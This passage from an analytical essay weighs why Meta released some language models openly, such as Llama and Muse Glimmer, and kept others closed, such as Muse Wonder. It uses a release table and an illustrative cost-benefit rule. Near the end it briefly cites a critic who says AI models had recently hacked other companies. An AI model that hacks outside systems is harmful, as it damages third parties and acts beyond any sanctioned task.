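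They would also need some independence from the people they investigate. Financial auditors face the same problem, since the company they examine pays them. American law therefore requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the chief executive, to hire a listed company's auditor. Meta could do the same for its AI auditor, although Zuckerberg's votes would still decide who sat on the committee.

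The standards due in January could add a check for hidden loyalties. The White House has good reason to want one for loyalties to a company's leaders or to a foreign government, but less reason to want auditors to examine the special versions that companies make for the US government. The administration is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. That would make it harder for Meta to ignore the auditors, but a rule about the government's own use of AI would probably have to come from Congress or the courts.

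## Principle or strategy: four explanations tested against the record

Neither Meta's safety rules nor its future auditors will establish why it gives some models away and keeps others closed. Four explanations are plausible, and each leads to different predictions.

Meta may have acted on principle, believing firmly that open weights protect people from concentrated power. If so, it should have released its best models even when this cost it sales. It should have been most willing to do so when it was near the lead, because the company with the best model has the most power to share. Its licences should also have let competitors build on them.

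If openness was a business strategy, Meta released models when doing so helped the company and stopped when it no longer did. Meta should then have become more closed once it had a lead or a product to sell, and used licences that protected its revenue.

If Meta applied a safety threshold, it should have withheld only the models that tests showed were too dangerous, whatever their rank or price. It would have kept a mediocre model with a dangerous ability closed and released an excellent one that was harmless.

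The last possibility is that Meta sincerely holds a principle but acts on it only when doing so requires little sacrifice. This is hard to distinguish from strategy, since in both cases Meta would keep a valuable model to itself. But if a release would bring Meta a small loss and no benefit, Meta would go ahead only if it held the principle.

### The releases in order

The table covers Meta's main language models from Llama 2 to Muse Wonder. The ranks come from several measures, so they are only a rough guide. The Llama ranks rest on exam scores, Raschka's estimate of the lag, and LMArena. Most of the Muse ranks come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the first Muse model 52 points in April, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026)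 gave the same model 43 in July, so scores from different months are not comparable. The firm also tested Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.3, but Muse Wonder's rank is Lambert's judgment.

| Model | Date | Weights | Licence | Rank against rivals | Did Meta sell access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open, except one size | Llama licence, with a ban on training rival models | Far behind GPT-4 | No |
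| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | Llama licence, without that ban | 71 days behind the best closed model | No |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open | Llama licence | Maverick about 32nd on LMArena | No |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | None | Fourth | No, but a few partners tried an API |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed | None | Joint fifth among developers | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Closed, then open from October as Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Behind the best Chinese open models when Meta opened it | Yes |
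| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 | Ahead of Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 31B on several tests | None announced |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed | None | Below the median of comparable models on a later index | Yes |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | None | Behind Claude Opus 5.5, about level with GPT-6 Astra | Yes |

The last six rows are very hard to reconcile with a firm principle. Meta gave away Llama when it was well behind, then kept Muse Wonder to itself once it had caught up. A company that wanted above all to stop the leaders from gathering power would have done the reverse.

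The business explanation fits the record much better. Meta did not charge for any of the Llama models it released, and every model it has kept closed was on sale except the first Muse Spark, which was in trials with possible customers. Muse Spark 1.2 was the only model that Meta both sold and released, and the release came ten weeks after sales began.

Each time Meta released an open Muse model, it had something better to sell. Size does not explain the pattern. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote on 12 October that Meta's record "splits by size", with a small model open and the flagship closed, but three days later Meta released the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open.

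The licences also fit a business explanation, because Meta attached fewer conditions to the less valuable model. Anyone can build a competing product on Muse Glimmer, whereas Muse Spark Open comes with revenue limits. But Glimmer's licence is also some evidence that Meta favours openness on principle when it has little to lose. Meta could have used its own restrictive licence for both models, but it gave up control of Glimmer by choosing Apache 2.0. It may have done so because it cared about openness, or only because it wanted developers to like the model.

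Nine releases are too few to show which explanation is right, especially because several things changed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Meta replaced the people in charge and prepared to sell access to its models, which also became capable enough to be rated "high risk" before safeguards were applied. Any of these changes could have led Meta to release its models less openly.

### Giving away what rivals sell

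A company can profit from giving away something expensive if people use it together with something the company sells. Economists call such products complements. When one becomes cheaper, people usually want more of the other.

Suppose a bakery pays $50 a month for an AI tool that writes and illustrates its advertisements, and $200 to show them on Instagram, which Meta owns. Most of the $50 goes to the company that supplies the tool's model. If the tool switches to a free model of similar quality and its price drops to $10, the supplier loses a customer. The bakery now has $40 to spare and can make more advertisements, so it may well spend more on Instagram.

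The supplier also has less money for training its next model, which helps Meta if the two compete. Meta could therefore gain from releasing Llama even if nobody outside the company improved it.

This works only if the company's free model is good enough to replace paid ones, and it works best if the company does not sell models itself and nobody else is giving away one as good. By the summer of 2026, Meta had begun to sell models, and Chinese developers were giving away equally good ones. In July, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. A week later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta's rivals already had to compete with free models, so publishing Muse Spark 1.1 would have put little additional pressure on them.

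Meta had also found a way to apply that pressure through pricing. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that when Meta began selling its own model, Zuckerberg called other laboratories' pricing "very extreme", with "very high margins". The article notes that Meta, like Google, can pay for its models out of advertising, while laboratories that depend on subscriptions and API fees cannot. If those laboratories cut their prices to keep customers, everyone who runs AI agents will pay less.

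A paid model can cost less to use than one that is free to download, because users still have to pay for the computers that run the downloaded model. Artificial Analysis put the running cost of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26, compared with $0.32 for GLM-5.2, whose weights are free.

Cheap access thus reduces rivals' income much as a free model does. It also brings Meta revenue and gives competitors no weights to study. Zuckerberg may have changed his strategy less than his shift on openness suggests, since he was still trying to lower the price of his rivals' product.

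However, customers are worse off under the new method because they get no copy of the model. If Meta raised the price, they could switch to GLM-5.2, but only because Z.ai has published it.

### A rule for deciding when to release

A company that thought only about costs and benefits could follow a simple rule and release a model when

ecosystem gains + protection from dependence > lost sales + lost lead + expected harm.

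Ecosystem gains are the improvements that outsiders make and the extra demand for the company's other products. Protection from dependence is the value of having tools and chips that suit the company's own models rather than a rival's. Lost sales come from customers who would download the model instead of paying for it. The lost lead is what competitors gain by studying the model. Expected harm is the damage a release might cause, multiplied by the chance that it does.

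The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are invented to show how the rule works. They are not estimates of Meta's real costs.

| | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Muse Wonder, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem gains | 600 | 250 | 400 |
| Protection from dependence | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost sales | 0 | 200 | 900 |
| Lost lead | 50 | 50 | 600 |
| Expected harm | 50 | 200 | 400 |
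| Balance | +800 | −100 | −1,400 |

In 2024 Meta had no sales of model access to lose by releasing its models openly, and outsiders had few other open models to work on. In 2026 it was selling access, and it gained less from openness because developers could choose among many good open models. Meta would lose so many sales and so much of its lead by releasing Muse Wonder openly that it would keep the model closed even if it were perfectly safe.

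Muse Spark 1.1 is a much closer case, and the result depends on how you measure harm. Suppose a release would add one chance in a thousand of an attack that does $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $200 million, as in the table. But if criminals can already download an equally dangerous model, the release might add only one chance in ten thousand, which reduces the expected harm to $20 million. The balance then rises from −$100 million to +$80 million, and the company should release the model.

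Sales matter just as much. After Meta launched Muse Wonder, customers who wanted its best model no longer bought the older ones. If releasing Muse Spark 1.1 now cost Meta only $50 million in sales and gave away none of its lead, the balance would be +100, even with the higher figure for harm. A company following the rule would therefore tend to publish a model soon after it had something better to sell, roughly as Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

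The rule so far leaves out the value to everyone else of spreading power. A company that cared about this would add that value to the benefits of release. If it set the value at $200 million, it would have released Muse Spark 1.1 but not Muse Wonder, so its principle would change only close decisions. To release Muse Wonder as well, it would have to set the value above $1.4 billion. A company with a safety threshold would refuse to release a sufficiently dangerous model whatever the other amounts were.

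Meta could therefore have become more closed without caring less about concentrated power. If Zuckerberg had valued the spread of power at $200 million in both years, he would have released Llama in 2024 and kept Muse Wonder closed in 2026. So his change of policy is poor evidence that he was insincere in 2024, and better evidence that there was a limit to what he would give up for the principle, if he held it.

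Companies also do not pay for most of the harm they cause. A firm that counted only its own lawsuits and lost customers would greatly underestimate the expected harm, which would push it toward releasing too much. It would also ignore most of the public benefit, which would push it toward releasing too little. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### "Massive advantage" and "incredibly valuable"

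Two of Zuckerberg's statements show that he came to value a lead more highly. In July 2024 he wrote that open-sourcing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". In August 2026 he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", although both times he was describing an industry in which nobody stayed ahead for long.

The later remark was about America's lead over other countries, but the reason he gave, that people "always want to use the most advanced models", applies equally to customers choosing between two American companies.

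Both statements can be correct. A short lead can still be worth a great deal to a company that earns money from it. In 2024 Meta sold no models, so being two months ahead would have earned it little. By the autumn of 2026 it had a paid API and a model near the top, and releasing that model openly would have lost it both customers and time.

Siegler had not expected the 2024 argument to last. He called it a good point "right now in this particular arms race" but thought the race would eventually slow down. Instead, it became closer. Artificial Analysis counted six laboratories with models above 50 points in July 2026, whereas only one or two had led for most of the time since late 2022. If Meta gave up little by releasing a model because competition was close, it should have given up even less in 2026. Meta therefore more likely changed course because it now had more to gain from being ahead.

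### Why close a model that was still behind?

Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, when three competitors had better models. This contradicts the common theory that companies give their models away when they are behind and keep them to themselves when they are ahead, although the theory does fit what Meta did with Llama and Muse Wonder.

Meta might still have had a strategic reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights. On the April index, the model trailed some closed models but scored higher than every open-weight model, so releasing the weights would have given Moonshot and Z.ai a better model than their own to learn from.

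By July, GLM-5.2 had caught up with Meta's updated version. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna had tied with Muse Spark 1.1 a month earlier. If Meta was protecting its lead over open models, very little of that lead remained by August.

A better explanation is that Meta wanted to sell its models. *Life After Llama*, an article published by the training company DeepLearning.AI, describes the closed launch and the private trial of the API as preparation to compete for business customers. Meta might reasonably have kept a mediocre model closed to learn how to run a paid service before it had a better model. Giving away one version and then charging for the next one three months later would also have been awkward.

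Meta's spending gave it another reason to look for customers, because a company that commits so much money will find it harder to give the results away. In October 2026 Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 Meta had been about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion, although "we haven't seen the models yet".

One chapter of the podcast is titled "Why the model is the product". The wording may be the podcast's, but the idea matters because Zuckerberg gave it in 2024 as a reason he might stop releasing models. By the time of the podcast, Meta was selling access to more than chatbots. Its developer page offers Muse Image, which generates pictures for one cent each.

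Safety could also explain the closure. Meta had rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and Wang gave this as the reason not to release it. Such a threshold would apply however far behind the model was, so on this point safety is a better explanation than the simple theory about laggards.

But in his August essay Zuckerberg took a more relaxed view of the same danger. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that "this has rarely become a significant issue". He said Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful examples began to appear. A safety threshold, by contrast, is meant to stop a release before anyone is hurt. Zuckerberg did add that laboratories should keep reducing these risks, and a chief executive can disagree with his safety team and still let it decide. Still, his essay makes it less likely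 that fear of biological weapons mattered most to him.

Wang's October rule, that Meta will generally not open its "most powerful models", also differs from a safety threshold. A threshold is based on what a model can do, and it doesn't move when the company builds a better one. Under Wang's rule, a model can become eligible for release simply because Meta has built a stronger one.

Safety is a reasonable argument for such a rule, because people understand the newest model's dangers least and a delay gives defenders time to prepare. A cautious laboratory might well release each model only after watching it in use for several months. But Wang gave capabilities as a reason separate from safety, and a company that wanted to keep selling its best model would adopt the same rule.

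### What the extra safety training shows

Meta did more to make Muse Spark Open safe than a company would if it cared only about attracting developers. According to the documentation, which Lambert quotes, additional training made the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta also advises anyone who deploys the model to add their own guardrails, because Meta's filters do not come with the weights.

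The delay fits the safety explanation too. On 10 August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta expected to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta released them more than nine weeks later, three days after Muse Wonder. Safety training may have caused the delay, or Meta may have preferred to have Muse Wonder on sale first.

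The extra training probably did little to reduce the total danger. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were already public and stronger on the index, so a criminal who found Meta's version too cautious could use one of them. Meta still had reason to do the training, because it stops careless users from getting dangerous answers by accident and because a developer should take care even when others don't.

If the Chinese models made the October release acceptable, though, they also weaken the case for keeping Muse Spark 1.1 closed in July. GLM-5.2 had the same general score as Meta's model and was free to download. Two models with the same score may differ in their knowledge of viruses, so Meta could have had a good reason to treat its own as more dangerous. Meta would need to show this with a direct comparison. The one it published for the first Muse Spark showed almost no difference between that model and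 the strongest open-weight model.

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it wrote that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Meta had launched a considerably better model that same week and kept it closed. The statement is defensible if "access" includes a paid API, but Meta made it in an announcement about releasing model weights.

No single explanation fits all the evidence well. Safety seems to have influenced how Meta prepared its open models and may have delayed them. Commercial considerations better explain which models it chose to open.

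### What others have made of Meta's motives

Most people who have judged Meta's motives, including some who agreed with what the company said, saw a good deal of self-interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes a typical verdict on the August essay from Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Lane called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open-source AI. He thought people would need shared access to good models to protect things like voting systems from AI hackers.

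Lane complained that if everybody used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if all of it were open source. This is overstated, because users of an open model can gain a great deal whoever designed it. But he was right that a world with one supplier of open models would still depend on that supplier for the next one. He wanted support for open-source AI that did not come from a large company.

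Ars Technica treated the essay and the new open models as another attempt to rescue a struggling strategy. It noted that both releases set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models closed and had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. A weaker competitor has an obvious reason to defend distillation, because it can learn more from the leaders' models than they can from its own.

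The software engineer Addy Osmani was more sympathetic when Meta closed Muse Spark. He wrote that competition, safety and regulation all pushed a company in Meta's position towards caution. He still hoped Meta would reconsider, and was inclined to agree with a commenter who had called the closure a serious but fixable mistake. *Life After Llama* was more critical of the effects and described the loss of America's leading champion of open weights as significant for developers.

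Lambert criticises Meta's licence, calling complicated, non-standard terms "an unnecessary strategic risk" for a laboratory trying to win users back. If he is right, a company that wanted only to spread its model, or only to influence developers, would have used a standard licence. Meta's choice suggests that it also wanted revenue from the companies that host the model, or at least the option to ask for it.

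There is less academic work on the question, and most of it is older. Before Meta's turn, Widder, Whittaker and West had warned that technology companies embrace openness when it lets them set the standards others build on. That describes Zuckerberg's hopes for Llama quite well, since he had openly said he wanted it to become a standard. Their argument casts doubt on whether such a standard would spread power, but it doesn't reveal a hidden motive.

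Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objected to the essay on different grounds. He pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wanted governments to pause the development of advanced AI. For Aguirre, it hardly matters whether Zuckerberg is sincere, because even a sincere attempt to give everyone superintelligence would be a disaster if nobody could control it.

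### A good argument from an interested party

Meta's motives do not determine whether open weights spread power. Self-interest is a good reason to check a company's argument, but the argument may still be right. A bookkeeper who can keep using an old model when the supplier changes its terms has that protection whether the supplier was generous or calculating.

Meta's retreat doesn't refute its earlier argument either. If closed models concentrate power, they still do so when Meta owns them. Its behaviour could even support the argument, since Zuckerberg warned in 2024 about companies that control the best models, and two years later Meta had one of those models and chose to keep control of it.

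Motives matter when Meta makes a claim that outsiders cannot check. Only Meta knows how much a release would have cost it, or whether executives discussed biology or revenue first. Such claims deserve less weight when they suit the company. The same caution applies to OpenAI and Anthropic when they argue that powerful models are too dangerous to release, because they sell access to theirs.

Knowing Meta's motives also helps predict what it will do next. If it released Llama out of conviction, people could expect it to continue when circumstances changed, but if it did so because Llama helped its business, they should expect it to stop when the business changed. A university that built its research on Llama in 2024 needed to know which was true, even if it fully agreed with Zuckerberg's letter.

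### A check that one company can withdraw

It is odd to rely on Meta for protection from powerful companies, because Meta is one of them and can stop releasing open models whenever it likes. It cannot take back the copies of Llama that people already have, but those copies fall further behind newer models each year.

Meta released no leading open model for the 18 months between April 2025 and October 2026. Anyone relying only on Meta's open models would have been left with Llama 4 while Meta's own customers moved on to three generations of Muse Spark. Most developers were better off because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their models.

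The check on power therefore came from having several developers who released weights, and it survived Meta's withdrawal. One way to measure its strength is the chance that every developer closes its models in the same year. If each had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of losing the whole supply of new open models would be 30 per cent with one developer and about one in 400 with five who decided independently.

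These developers do not decide independently, though, so they are a weaker check than their number suggests. The Chinese government could order all its developers to stop at once, and if there were a 10 per cent chance of that, adding a sixth Chinese developer would hardly reduce the risk of losing them all. An organisation that refuses to use Chinese models already has fewer choices. Commercial pressure could also affect every developer, and Lambert reports that other prominent developers of open models now use revenue limits much like Meta's.

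Hosting companies may also depend on Meta. Constantin notes that Nebius, a Dutch firm that offers Muse Spark Open to customers, has a commitment from Meta worth up to $27 billion. There is no sign that Meta has used this to influence how Nebius runs the model, but Nebius would have to think carefully before disputing the licence with Meta.

Meta's choices still matter to American users who want a domestic model, though less since Amazon published a stronger one. In October, Lambert also heard rumours of strong open models from other American organisations.

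Meta could make its contribution more dependable by committing to it in advance. For example, it could promise to publish the weights of every model nine months after launch unless the model fails a named safety test. If a model failed, Meta would publish the test result. The nine-month delay would let Meta sell each model while it was new. Outsiders could plan around the release date and tell whether any further delay was for safety or for profit.
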